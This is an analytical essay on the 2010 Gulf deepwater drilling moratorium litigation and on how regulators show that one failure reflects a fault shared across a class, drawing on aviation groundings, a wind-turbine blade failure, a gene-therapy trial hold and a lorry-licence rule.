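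Feldman then turned to alternatives, the point on which the agency had lost in *State Farm*. He saw no sign that Salazar had considered suspending particular rigs until they complied with the new safety rules. The regulations seemed to him to contemplate individual decisions, because they authorized the suspension of "all or any part of a lease or unit area". That wording is weak support for his view, since it also covers "all". His stronger point was that the government had not explained why a rig-by-rig suspension, an obvious alternative, would not work.

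Feldman also found that the moratorium threatened irreparable economic harm. Courts seldom treat financial loss as irreparable, because a company can usually recover the money later, but he relied on an exception for losses that are especially hard to value. Some of the companies had already lost contracts, and he thought more losses were inevitable. He also expected rigs to leave for other parts of the world and the region to lose jobs as a result.

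The government cited figures suggesting that the harm to Hornbeck was limited. In a June 4 filing to investors, three days before it sued, Hornbeck had reported that 21 of the 55 vessels in its newer offshore fleet were supporting deepwater drilling in the Gulf. That work brought in roughly 35% of its revenue, and the company expected enough cash to meet its needs for the rest of 2010. Interior also argued that the order affected less than 1% of the Gulf's 3,600 oil and gas structures. That percentage is not very informative, because Hornbeck's customers were drilling new wells, and the order stopped nearly all such work in deep water.

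### What Interior had put in writing in May

The U.S. Department of the Interior defended the moratorium in two court filings, *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2010), dated June 16, and *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* (2010), filed the day after Feldman ruled. Their defence was stronger than anything Salazar had published in May. Under the *Chenery* rule, a court judges an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted, so it matters which of these arguments were already in the May documents.

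When Salazar ordered the moratorium, the cause of the blowout was still unknown. He acknowledged in the Safety Report that investigators were still working and said he would refine his measures once they finished. His lawyers argued that the regulation did not require him to find a "systemic failure" across the industry first. Feldman counted the unknown cause against the order. An unexplained failure means that other rigs might share the fault, but does not show that they do. Whether that possibility justifies a halt depends on how likely it is and how bad the result would be. It was already clear from the spill in the Gulf how bad it could be. Feldman's opinion does not estimate the likelihood. It only cites two points from the report: the rate of blowouts per well had not increased, and there had been only about three blowouts between 1969 and the Deepwater Horizon accident, none of them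 in the Gulf.

Interior documented the shared technology only in part. Salazar had recommended better blowout preventers and new inspection procedures for the whole industry, which implies that he thought the weaknesses were widespread. His staff had also used the shear-ram studies. But the government's lawyers first stated the conclusion directly in the stay motion of June 23, the day after Feldman ruled. They wrote that Interior had determined that certain risk factors probably caused the accident, and that these "are shared by the rigs whose operations were suspended". A sentence like that in the May order, with a page of support, would have answered Feldman's main objection.

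Interior's argument about response capacity applied whether or not the other rigs shared the failed rig's faults. BP and the government had already committed enormous resources to one spill. A second deepwater blowout could overwhelm that effort, according to a sworn declaration by Robert LaBelle that the government attached to its opposition. Even if the other 33 rigs were exactly as safe in June as they had been in March, an accident on one of them would have done more damage in June because fewer ships and crews were free to respond.

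The May papers barely mentioned that the spill was tying up response resources. Salazar had noted in the report that the disaster "is commanding the Department of Interior's resources", and in the order he found a threat "under current conditions" without saying which conditions. Feldman dealt with the argument in one sentence and a footnote, where he called the report's remark "a disturbing admission". He could fairly have replied that the argument did not support a fixed six-month halt. The oil stopped flowing on July 15, and the argument grew weaker as the clean-up released ships and crews.

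The lawyers also argued that Interior did not have to state its findings formally. They said a court could uphold the order if it could make out the reasons from the administrative record, particularly when the agency was acting in an emergency. The argument was respectable, and Feldman quoted the rule that a court will uphold an unclear decision if it can reasonably discern the agency's path. But Interior had not yet filed the record, so Feldman had only the report, the order, the notice and some sworn declarations with documents attached. Hornbeck had sued ten days after the order, so a regulator in Salazar's position has little time to assemble its evidence.

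As an alternative ground, Interior argued that the need to install safety equipment, under paragraph (c), could support the suspensions on its own. Feldman quoted the paragraph and noted that the report gave no timetable for the new measures, but he never decided whether this ground was enough by itself. Louisiana, which opposed the moratorium, gave the argument some support. It accepted that operators needed more safety measures and objected only to the length of the suspensions, because it thought thirty days would be enough.

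### The second moratorium

On the day he lost, Salazar announced that he would appeal and issue a new order. He asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, to suspend the injunction during the appeal. Two of the three judges refused on July 8. In their order, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), they explained that he had not shown any likelihood that companies would start drilling before the appeal was decided. They said he could ask again if drilling was about to start. Judge James Dennis would have granted the request.

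On July 12, Salazar withdrew the first order and issued the second, which relied on the same two paragraphs of the regulation (Loftspring, 2010, *U.S. Issues New Deepwater Drilling Suspension*). The second order covered any well drilled from a floating facility with a blowout preventer, according to a copy of Interior's explanatory notes in Reef Relief Founders' *Q's and A's*, and would run until November 30. In *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling*, the U.S. Department of the Interior stressed that the suspension was now based on drilling technology instead of water depth. In practice, it covered the same operations. Southwick had no doubt that the two orders were the same "in scope and substance".

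According to Resilience's *This is now* (2010), the explanation had grown from one page in May to 22 pages and a seven-page supplement. Salazar wrote that he saw "a clear threat". He denied that he had to weigh economic harm against it, but discussed the economic effects in case he was wrong. He now also had a document on alternatives, *Options regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (Bromwich, 2010), a memorandum that Michael Bromwich, who ran the bureau that had replaced MMS, had sent him two days earlier.

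Salazar also answered Feldman's point about the industry's safety record, writing that it was "of limited relevance" because deepwater drilling had begun in earnest only in the late 1990s. The government later filed a table, under the title *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*, matching such statements to pages in its record. Salazar's argument is reasonable, and courts usually defer to an agency on this kind of prediction, though the companies could reply that a short record without major blowouts is still some evidence of safety.

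Interior cited 618 new documents, totaling more than 6,000 pages, in support of its second order, issued in July. On September 1, Feldman noted that documents already available in May had anticipated nearly every statement in that order. He was criticizing the agency for presenting an old decision as new, but his observation also suggests that Interior could have written a similar order in May if it had taken the time to explain its reasoning.

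The second order raised the question of whether the case was moot. A case is normally moot once a ruling can no longer affect the parties, but there is an exception when a defendant voluntarily stops the disputed conduct and may start again. The appeals judges sent the question back to Feldman, who applied the exception because Salazar had replaced the moratorium with one that was much the same. He added that there was "no rational nexus" between the blowout and finding every other deepwater operator guilty.

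On September 29 the Fifth Circuit dismissed the government's appeal. Salazar had withdrawn the only order that the injunction blocked, so the injunction was, in the majority's words, "legally and practically dead". The judges expressed no view on whether the first moratorium had been lawful. Dennis dissented again, pointing out that the court had a record of almost 4,000 pages and could have decided whether Interior had acted arbitrarily.

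Salazar lifted the suspension on October 12, about seven weeks early. On October 1, Bromwich had reported on drilling safety, blowout containment and spill response and recommended ending the suspension completely, as Salazar recounts in the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*. Operators could resume if they met the new safety requirements. The case therefore ended without a court deciding whether the fuller July explanation was good enough.

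### Contempt, and permits that did not come

Hornbeck then asked for its legal fees, arguing that Interior had defied the injunction. Feldman agreed on February 2, 2011, and found Interior in contempt. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the ruling, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011), Interior had failed to ask the court to send the matter back to the agency, had kept declaring that it would restore the moratorium, and had told operators to expect a new one. Feldman later approved an award of about $530,000.

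The complaint had some substance. Six days after the injunction, an industry lawyer heard at a meeting with Salazar and his officials that they intended to issue a second moratorium. He took this as a signal that companies should not pay to restart. The injunction may have had very little effect on drilling for that reason, and the Fifth Circuit then counted the lack of drilling against the government's request for a stay.

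The Fifth Circuit reversed the contempt finding in November 2012, by two votes to one, and in April 2013 replaced that opinion with a revised one that reached the same result. Southwick reasoned that Interior had to obey only what the injunction actually said. Feldman had barred officials from enforcing the May order but not from writing another, "or even an identical, moratorium". Hornbeck had also argued that Congress never gave Interior power to impose a six-month halt on all drilling. If Feldman had based the injunction on that ground, Southwick wrote, it would have been "a very different case". But Feldman had not ruled on that argument, and he had blocked the order only for "a procedural failure to explain".

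Judge Jennifer Elrod, in dissent, thought this gave the government an incentive to find creative ways around court orders. Her worry is reasonable, and Southwick himself called the company's victory "fleeting". But the result is consistent with *Chenery*, where the Supreme Court upheld the SEC's second order. To win lasting relief from a class-wide suspension, a company has to show that the agency lacks the power to impose it, or that the evidence cannot support it however the agency rewrites the order.

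Drilling did not resume when Interior lifted the second moratorium. Ensco, a rig company, had sued over the July order, and by early 2011 it was asking the court to make Interior decide five permit applications in which it had an interest. In *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar* (2011), Judge Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found that permits had taken about two weeks on average before the accident. These five had waited four to about nine months. Interior blamed the delays on strained resources and new rules, and argued that it had returned four of the applications for correction.

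*Ensco* was decided under a different clause of section 706 from *Hornbeck*, one that lets courts compel agency action that has been "unreasonably delayed". The offshore statute sets no deadline for drilling permits, but it gives Interior thirty days to rule on exploration plans, which come before permits. Feldman used that figure and ordered officials to decide the five applications within thirty days, leaving them free to refuse. An appeals court had once declined to speed up one drug company's application because others would have to wait longer. Feldman saw no such unfairness in *Ensco*. "Where there should be a queue, there is instead an untended pile," he wrote, because Interior appeared not to be acting on any of the applications that the moratorium had covered.

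Evidence of danger played little part in the decision. Once a regulator has formally ended a suspension, it can no longer cite the hazard as a reason for not deciding applications, and a judge asks mainly how long it has taken and what other work it has had. Under that approach, an agency that still thinks the technology unsafe would do better to renew the suspension, with reasons, than to let applications pile up.

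### The dispute over the ruling

Critics attacked the June injunction at once. Holly Doremus, an environmental law professor, wrote in Legal Planet's *stay denied in appeal of offshore moratorium decision* (2010) that it was "hardly irrational" to stop new drilling until investigators understood the causes. She also objected that Feldman had criticized the 500-foot line without citing evidence that drilling beyond 500 feet was safe. That objection reverses the usual burden, because the agency has to explain its line, but a judge who demands a reason for 500 feet should not assume that deeper wells are harmless.

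Her argument about injury was better. In a version of the article published by the Center for Progressive Reform, she noted that the plaintiffs held no Gulf leases and had to show that the moratorium would irreparably harm them. If nobody was going to drill during the appeal, as the Fifth Circuit assumed, lifting the moratorium would bring the supply companies no business. The appeals judges could have raised this point against Hornbeck, but they used it only against Salazar. The companies' best reply was that drillers were holding back because Salazar had already promised a second order.

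Cynthia Drew, a law professor at the University of Miami, argued in *The Gulf Deepwater Drilling Moratorium Litigation* (2010) that Feldman had given too little weight to the discretion Congress had granted the Secretary. She also faulted him for counting mainly economic harm when he considered the public interest, although the spill had closed nearly a third of the Gulf to fishing. That criticism seems right. Feldman described the damage to the coast early in his opinion, but his discussion of the public interest covered jobs, energy supplies and the regional economy, not the harm a second spill would do.

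She also complained that he had not cited *Chevron*. That objection was never very strong, because the parties argued more about evidence and explanation than about what the statute meant, and it has lost most of its force since *Loper Bright*.

The predicted economic collapse had not happened by late August. Drew quotes a New York Times report that only 2 of the 33 rigs had left the Gulf and that oil-related unemployment claims were in the hundreds. She suggests that the companies may have stayed because of their early court victory, so the figures don't show that Feldman's forecast was wrong. By the following February, Ensco had sent a rig to French Guiana.

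Environmental advocates tended to compare the moratorium to grounding aircraft. David Guest, an attorney at Earthjustice, said it would be reasonable to ground a fleet of 747s after a crash until investigators found the cause. The comparison is strongest if the rigs are as alike as aircraft of one model, but in May Interior had not explained whether they were.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2010) urged the Fifth Circuit to uphold the injunction, arguing that the government had abandoned evidence-based rulemaking and had not accounted for all the economic activity connected with offshore drilling. The second complaint depends on whether the law required Salazar to count those costs. The offshore statute favours "expeditious and orderly development, subject to environmental safeguards", but the suspension regulation mentions only harm and equipment. Salazar's position in July that a threat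 relieved him of any duty to balance was at least arguable.

The narrow ground of the injunction is stronger than the critics allow. Salazar had stopped an industry's new wells with a one-page order that did not define the class it covered, and he had relied on a report that misdescribed its experts' views. Feldman's broader remarks are harder to defend. Asking whether all trains are dangerous because one crashed makes the inference sound absurd, but the answer depends on what the trains have in common and how much damage the next crash would do. Doremus thought both courts had erred on the first moratorium, and she added in *Interior Hits the Pause Button Again* (2010) that the second moratorium "should pass muster" even if they had been right.

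### How much weight the injunction carries

*Hornbeck* is weak precedent. A district court's decision binds the parties, but no other judge has to follow it, even on the same court. Feldman issued only a preliminary ruling, after two weeks of litigation and before Interior had filed its record. The Fifth Circuit never reviewed his reasoning on the merits, and it marked its September dismissal as unpublished and not precedent. It did publish its 2013 contempt opinion, which binds courts in that circuit on what the injunction prohibited. There the court did not decide whether the May order was unlawful, and wrote only that violations like those Feldman identified would, "if significant", justify considering an injunction.

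Lawyers can still cite the case for its reasoning, which can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, Interior failed to explain why the danger extended beyond one rig, and could try again. Southwick read the injunction this way, and Feldman came close to it when he declined to treat the second moratorium by itself as contempt. On the broad reading, one accident of unknown cause cannot justify stopping a whole class. Feldman's question about airplanes and his September remark about the missing nexus point toward this reading. An operator arguing for it has to rely on those passages, because no appeals court adopted the broad reading and Interior kept a nearly identical moratorium in force for three months.

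## Showing that other sites or products share the fault

A regulator who has seen one unit fail has to explain what connects it to the others. If the engineers designed the ski-lift grip too thin, all sixty lifts have the fault. If a foundry poured one bad batch of steel, only the lifts with grips from that batch have it. If a mechanic cracked the grip by servicing it the wrong way, the fault extends to every owner who services grips that way, and perhaps to nobody else. If the operator ran the lift in winds that the manual forbids, the accident is weak evidence against owners who stop their lifts in high wind.

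Under each explanation, therefore, a different class of lifts would share the fault, and a regulator who acts before knowing the cause has to choose which class to suspend. Inspectors can test that choice by taking apart grips on other lifts, and they may find cracks long before anyone agrees on what caused them. Judge Feldman's main objection in *Hornbeck* was that Interior had not connected the failed rig to the other 33. The Federal Aviation Administration routinely makes this kind of connection using a written test.

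### The aviation test

Under section 39.5 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in one product and judges that the same problem is "likely to exist or develop" in others that share its type design. A type design is, roughly, the set of drawings and specifications that the FAA approved for a model. The directive is a binding order about a model of aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. Most directives require an inspection or repair, but some prohibit flight until the owner has done the work. The test is about sixty years old. A federal plain-language guide, also called *Airworthiness Directives*, reprints an earlier version that has source notes from 1964 and 1965 and required the same two findings.

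Under section 39.5, "likely" means more than possible but less than proven. The rule covers conditions that may yet develop, so an aircraft that passes inspection today can still belong to the class. The FAA must find an unsafe condition, but it doesn't have to find the cause. This test comes from the FAA's regulation, not from Congress. The emergency statute requires only the Administrator's opinion that a safety emergency exists. But an agency must follow its regulations while they are in force, so an owner could challenge a directive under section 39.5 even if the statute would have allowed the same order.

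A directive covers an aircraft even if its owner has already modified the part. The owner can propose another way of dealing with the danger, and an FAA manager may approve it if it gives an acceptable level of safety. In the lift example, the agency could close every lift, including the twenty with a second grip, and the owners of those twenty could then apply to reopen. The regulator wouldn't have to examine every unit before acting, but each of those owners would have to show that her unit is different and would lose money while she waits.

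### Common design: the MD-11 in 2025

On November 4, 2025, an MD-11 cargo jet operated by UPS lost its left engine and pylon, the structure that holds the engine to the wing, as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky. All three pilots and 12 people on the ground died, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail of Missed Clues*. UPS and FedEx stopped flying their MD-11s three days later, on the recommendation of Boeing, which had taken over the original manufacturer. On November 8 the FAA prohibited all MD-11s from flying until operators had inspected and corrected them by an approved method. The published order, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), affected 109 American aircraft.

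The FAA wrote that the cause of the detachment was "currently under investigation". It generalized from one aircraft to 109 in a single sentence that repeated the words of section 39.5. Six days later, it replaced the order with one covering 167 aircraft, adding the DC-10 and the MD-10, the MD-11's older relatives. This time it gave a reason, that their engine-pylon structure was similar in design.

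A judge who insisted on detailed reasoning could find these orders almost as poorly explained as Interior's one-page moratorium. But the FAA had a much stronger basis for inferring that other MD-11s shared the fault, because one manufacturer built them from one set of drawings, while Interior had not shown what the rigs had in common. The case for extending the orders to the DC-10 was weaker, because "similar" pylons might differ in the part that broke, which the FAA did not identify. Courts had little occasion to examine this reasoning, since the two largest operators had already stopped flying the planes.

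Evidence of a shared fault accumulated afterwards. The federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found fatigue cracks in two places in a rear lug of the pylon. FreightWaves' *NTSB links fatigue cracks to fatal crash of UPS cargo jet* reports that the aircraft had completed 21,043 cycles and was not due for a detailed inspection of the lugs until 29,200. Another MD-11 could therefore have had the same cracks even if its maintenance was up to date.

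The bearing inside the lugs had also broken. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues Update on UPS MD-11 Investigation*, its cracks started at a groove that was part of the design, and Boeing had told operators in 2011 about four similar failures on three other MD-11s. Boeing concluded then that such a failure "would not result in a safety of flight condition", according to FlightGlobal. In its letter to operators, Boeing recommended replacing worn-out bearings with ones that had no groove, but the NTSB noted that the letter did not prohibit installing the old kind again.

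Earlier failures in other units are about the most direct evidence of a shared fault that a regulator can have. The failures in this case were already fourteen years old, and the FAA did not mention them in either of its November orders. If an operator had sued, the *Chenery* rule would have stopped the government's lawyers from offering them as a new reason for the grounding.

The FAA lifted the ban in May 2026 after approving Boeing's procedure for returning MD-11s to service. Airlines first had to replace a structural component, according to FreightWaves' *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*. FedEx resumed flights that month, but UPS had already retired its MD-11s, according to Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review*. By December, FedEx had 28 in service and planned to retire them by 2032 (Le Journal de l'Aviation, *FedEx commande 16 Boeing 777F et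 777-8F pour remplacer ses MD-11*, 2026).

In July 2026 poor inspection gained ground as an explanation. UPS had never required the detailed inspections that Boeing recommended years earlier, according to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026). UPS replied that Boeing's own guidance had led it not to adopt them, according to Betz's *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (2026). If poor inspection were the only cause, it would be hard to justify having grounded an airline that inspected properly. But better inspection would only have caught the cracks sooner, and the groove and the earlier failures suggest that the design produced them.

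In late November 2026, a FedEx MD-11 overran a runway in Miami in rain and with a reported tailwind (AVweb's *FedEx MD-11 Overruns Runway in Miami*). The plane was the same model, but the weather was specific to that landing. Unless investigators find something wrong with the brakes or another system, the FAA would struggle to base a section 39.5 finding on that accident.

### Maintenance practice: the DC-10 in 1979

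The FAA had grounded the DC-10 once before, after a very similar accident. On May 25, 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine and pylon while taking off from Chicago, and 273 people died. Investigators first suspected a broken bolt. The FAA ordered airlines to inspect their pylons but let aircraft that passed keep flying.

The Airline Passengers Association thought inspections were not enough and sued the FAA. On June 5 Aubrey Robinson, a federal district judge in Washington, issued a temporary restraining order directing the agency to ground the DC-10 fleet. The next day the FAA Administrator, Langhorne Bond, suspended the DC-10's type certificate, the approval that lets a model fly. By then, inspectors had found cracks in the pylons of other DC-10s, including some that airlines had already checked.

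The passengers' case is a rare example of a court pushing a regulator towards a class-wide suspension, but it is a weak precedent because Robinson ruled within days on a temporary basis and Bond's own order soon overtook his. The inspections are more instructive. The FAA had first chosen them as a lighter measure, which Feldman later thought Interior should have considered, and abandoned that approach when inspected aircraft turned out to have cracks.

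In December 1979 the NTSB concluded that mechanics had damaged the pylon during maintenance. They had removed the engine and pylon as one unit with a forklift, although the manufacturer recommended taking the engine off first. American and Continental both used the forklift method, and inspectors found similar damage in both fleets. United used an overhead hoist and had no such damage. The NTSB also blamed the pylon's design, which made it easy to damage.

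Bond had therefore grounded some airlines whose methods were harmless. That doesn't make his order unreasonable, since nobody knew on June 6 that the forklift mattered, and investigators learned it by comparing the airlines' fleets. A regulator who halts a class on one theory should be ready to release part of it when inspections support a different theory. Bond restored the certificate on July 13.

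In June the FAA also barred foreign-registered DC-10s from American airspace, although European authorities had inspected their own fleets and let them fly again. In *British Caledonian Airways v. Bond* (1981), the D.C. Circuit held that this was unlawful because an international convention required the United States to accept another country's airworthiness certificates if that country's standards met the international minimum. The ruling was about treaty duties, so it gives little help to an American owner who thinks the evidence was too weak.

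### Two accidents that look alike: the 737 MAX in 2019

The FAA had good evidence of a shared fault in the Boeing 737 MAX four months before it grounded the model. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Boeing's analysis showed that one faulty sensor could make the flight-control software push the nose down repeatedly, and every aircraft of the type had that software. In November the FAA issued an airworthiness directive, which meant it had found the condition likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the type. But the directive only required changes to the flight manual, telling pilots how to respond.

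In an internal assessment that December, the FAA estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix because it judged that trained pilots could cope in the meantime. A regulator deciding whether to halt a whole class has to judge how dangerous the fault is until it is fixed, as well as whether the class shares it.

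An Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day and the EU followed. On March 12 the acting head of the FAA, Daniel Elwell, said that the agency's review had found no systemic performance issues and no basis for a grounding. He grounded the model on March 13, after parts found in the wreckage and refined satellite tracking indicated that the flight had been similar to that of the Lion Air MAX that crashed in October 2018. In his emergency order, he said that the similarity warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause".

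Section 39.5 requires more than a possibility that other products share the fault. Elwell did not need to make that finding because he used an emergency order instead of a directive. The order remained in force until November 2020. Critics of the FAA mostly complained that he had waited too long, a concern that someone who reads only *Hornbeck* could miss. Requiring proof of a common cause before any halt would have kept the MAX flying longer.

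### Factory faults: a door plug and a wind turbine blade

On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The plug is a panel that fills an exit opening that an airline with fewer seats does not need. The next day the FAA grounded only the 737-9s with that plug, about 171 aircraft, and not those with working doors in the same opening.

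The FAA knew then that a nearly new aircraft had lost the plug, but not why. Within days, both United and Alaska reported loose hardware on other aircraft. The FAA required inspections of 40 aircraft before it would approve a procedure for the rest, and it let the aircraft return to service from January 24. The NTSB later found that four bolts had been missing from the Alaska plug after workers at Boeing's factory opened it for a repair. The plug's design was sound when the bolts were in place. The aircraft shared a factory with poor control over such work, and the loose hardware was the first evidence of it.

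An older model, the 737-900ER, has the same plug. The FAA recommended that operators check its bolts but did not ground it, noting that the model had flown more than 11 million hours without this problem. Such a record is evidence against a design fault. It would be weaker evidence if the suspected cause were metal fatigue, which appears only after years of use. That may partly explain why the FAA did not exempt the old DC-10s in 2025.

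In July 2024 a turbine blade broke at Vineyard Wind, an offshore wind farm near Massachusetts, and pieces washed up on the beaches of Nantucket. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, a successor to the agency that regulated the Deepwater Horizon, stopped power production and further turbine construction at that site but did not halt other wind farms. Most other large projects off the American coast used turbines from a different manufacturer.

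Within two weeks GE Vernova, which made the turbine, said that workers at its factory in Gaspé, Quebec, had not bonded the blade properly and that its quality checks should have caught the defect. It saw no sign of a design flaw. It began re-examining the roughly 150 blades made there, using existing ultrasound data. In January 2025 the bureau let the project resume, on condition that the company remove the Gaspé blades.

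Halting one site was sensible if the fault came from one factory, but only as a proxy for halting the use of that factory's blades. Had GE Vernova sent Gaspé blades to three wind farms, a regulator who halted only the farm with the broken blade would have left the same danger at the other two. The company also told the regulator what the shared fault was. Regulators depend heavily on manufacturers for such evidence, and GE Vernova had a commercial reason to blame one factory's workmanship rather than the design of a turbine it was selling worldwide. The blade inspections were a check on that account.

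### A shared ingredient: the 2003 gene-therapy hold

Products that are otherwise quite different can share a risk because they share an ingredient. In a trial in Paris, doctors treated about ten children with a severe inherited immune deficiency, using a modified retrovirus, called a vector, to insert a working gene into their blood stem cells. Most of the children improved greatly, but one developed a leukaemia-like illness in 2002, and the doctors then reported a second case.

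On January 14, 2003, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) placed a hold on 27 American trials that used retroviral vectors in blood stem cells. Some of the trials concerned other diseases and genes. The FDA knew of no patient in them who had developed leukaemia.

A retroviral vector inserts its gene at unpredictable places in a patient's DNA, and it can switch on a neighbouring gene that makes cells multiply. Researchers found that in both children the vector had landed near LMO2, a gene already linked to childhood leukaemia. Any vector of this type could in principle do the same in any patient, so the FDA could use the mechanism and the two cases as evidence of a shared risk and did not need a case in each trial.

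The FDA's rules also made a hold easier to defend than a grounding. Under 21 CFR 312.42, it may stop a trial that exposes people to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", or one whose sponsor has not supplied enough information to assess the risks. In the second case, the FDA does not have to show that a vector is dangerous. A sponsor could have argued in January 2003 that its own vector was safer, but it would have had trouble producing the data to show it.

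The FDA consulted outside advisers in February and then let trials resume case by case, considering how ill the patients were and whether they had alternatives. Four children from the Paris trial eventually developed leukaemia, as did one in a similar London trial, but doctors who used the same type of vector for a different immune deficiency saw no leukaemia for many years. The vector was part of the cause, and the inserted gene or the disease itself seems to have mattered too.

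### Restricting a class of lorry drivers

American courts recently had to decide whether a few crashes could justify restricting a class of people. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) sets the standards for commercial driver's licences, which states issue. In August 2025 a lorry driver from India was accused of making an illegal U-turn in Florida that killed three people. Boston 25 News' *Appeals court says US wrongly withheld highway funds to NY* says that the crash added urgency to the government's concerns about drivers' qualifications. On September 29 the FMCSA issued an interim rule, without prior public comment, that stopped states from issuing commercial licences to most drivers whose legal home is abroad. Drivers in three visa categories remained eligible. The agency cited five fatal crashes that year.

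In *Rivera Lujan v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2025), a divided D.C. Circuit panel blocked the rule on November 13, using the agency's own figures. Foreign-domiciled drivers held about 5% of commercial licences, but the five crashes were about 0.2% of the 2,399 fatal crashes involving large lorries and buses up to late September. If those drivers had been in fatal crashes as often as other drivers, they would have been involved in about 120.

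The comparison is less damaging to the agency than it looks. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson pointed out that the agency had cited "at least" five crashes and never claimed to have listed them all, so 0.2% is a minimum. The comparison also uses drivers' share of licences rather than their share of miles driven. The majority had firmer support in the FMCSA's admission that it lacked enough rigorous evidence of a measurable link between a driver's country of domicile and safety. The agency also expected less experienced drivers to replace the excluded ones, which could have made the roads more dangerous.

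Henderson thought that five crashes and 12 deaths were enough. She noted that three of the five drivers had earlier citations for speeding or ignoring signals, and that another had failed his first skills test. She added that the drivers' foreign records might have revealed worse. But that is speculation, since no American official had read those records, and the crashes alone could not show that drivers in the class were more dangerous than others.

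The panel also found that the FMCSA had probably lacked good cause to skip public comment. The FAA had also skipped it when it grounded the MD-11 that same week, but the FAA could point to an engine that had come off an aircraft and to 109 other aircraft of the same design. The FMCSA had only a legal category of people, and nothing about it explained why any of the five drivers had crashed.

In February 2026, after receiving more than 8,000 comments and consulting the states, the agency adopted nearly the same limits in a final rule, FMCSA's *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Drivers Licenses (CDL)* (2026), which took effect on March 16. On May 5, a different panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to block the rule, again by two votes to one, in *Rivera Lujan v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2026).

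The agency now called the crashes merely "illustrative". It argued instead that drivers with past offences are more likely to crash and that states cannot see foreign driving records. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the drivers did not seriously contest either point. The agency no longer needed to show that foreign drivers crash more often, because it claimed only that nobody could check them as carefully as American drivers.

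A regulator facing a class of machines can make the same argument. If it cannot show that the other units share the fault, it may still be able to show that nobody can yet check whether they do. The FDA's second ground for a hold works in the same way. This argument is dangerous because it has no obvious limit, since a regulator can always find something it has been unable to verify. A court should at least ask whether the missing information is known to predict harm, as driving records do.

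The class may also be wider than the stated reason justifies. The final rule excludes people who came to the United States as children and probably have no foreign driving record. Katsas accepted their exclusion, partly because licensing clerks kept misreading the codes on their work permits, and said that agencies have wide discretion over where to draw lines. He was far more lenient than Feldman was about Interior's 500-foot line, although Katsas had a long explanation to review and Feldman did not.

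The May ruling decided only whether to block the rule while the case continued, and Katsas called the legal questions "at least fairly contestable". A third panel heard the case on September 15, according to Land Line's *State puts an end to non-domiciled CDLs*, and had not ruled by November. There, the drivers' lawyers still argued that the agency had no data showing that these drivers are less safe. The FMCSA's lawyers replied in their brief that the rule does not depend on such data (Land Line's *Non-domiciled CDL fight shifts into high gear*).

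About 194,000 drivers stand to lose their licences. Land Line's *One by one, non-domiciled CDL holders seek exemption* reports that five people have asked for exemptions, one of them arguing that he has never had a traffic ticket. Like an aircraft owner using section 39.19, he accepts that the rule covers his class and tries to show that his own case is different.

### What one incident can prove

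Suppose the sixty lifts have together run for 1,000 lift-years when the first grip fails. The obvious estimate is one failure per 1,000 lift-years, but a single event leaves the rate very uncertain. The exact 95% interval runs from about one failure in 40,000 lift-years to about one in 180, a roughly 220-fold range. The count alone is too little evidence for the agency to show that the lifts are dangerous or for the owner to show that they are safe.

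Estimating the probability that the fault is shared takes a different calculation, which starts with how plausible a shared fault was before the accident. Suppose the engineers would have put that at 10%, and would expect 1.0 failures over those 1,000 lift-years if the grips have a shared fault and 0.1 if they do not. The chance of exactly one failure is then about 37% with a shared fault and 9% without, so one failure is about four times as likely if the fault is shared. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by that ratio gives about 0.45 to 1, or a probability of about 31%.

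The agency then inspects twenty other lifts and finds nothing wrong. If a shared fault would show in a fifth of units, each inspection had an 80% chance of finding nothing even with the fault present. The chance of twenty clean inspections in a row was only about 1.2%, so the probability of a shared fault falls from 31% to about 0.5%. If two grips had broken before any inspections, the same method would put that probability at about 82%, which is why the second MAX crash mattered so much.

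| Evidence | Probability that the fault is shared |
|---|---|
| Before any failure | 10% |
| One failure | 31% |
| One failure, then twenty clean inspections | 0.5% |
| The same, if inspectors would miss half the visible cases | 5% |
| Two failures, no inspections | 82% |

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the engineers had started at 1%, one failure would raise their estimate only to about 4%, and if they had started at 50%, it would raise it to 80%. Evidence about design, parts and suppliers helps set the starting figure. That figure should be higher for products built to the same drawing than for products that only belong to the same industry, so the FAA had more reason to fear for the other MD-11s than a regulator would have for sixty lifts by sixty different makers.

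Clean inspections are useful evidence only if an inspector could have seen the fault. If no inspector could, twenty clean results leave the figure at 31%. UPS's mechanics had looked at the pylon mount on the Louisville aircraft in 2021, according to FreightWaves, and the DC-10s that passed inspection in 1979 had cracks. Interior made a similar argument about the 27 rigs that had passed inspection, but it needed evidence of what the old inspections could miss.

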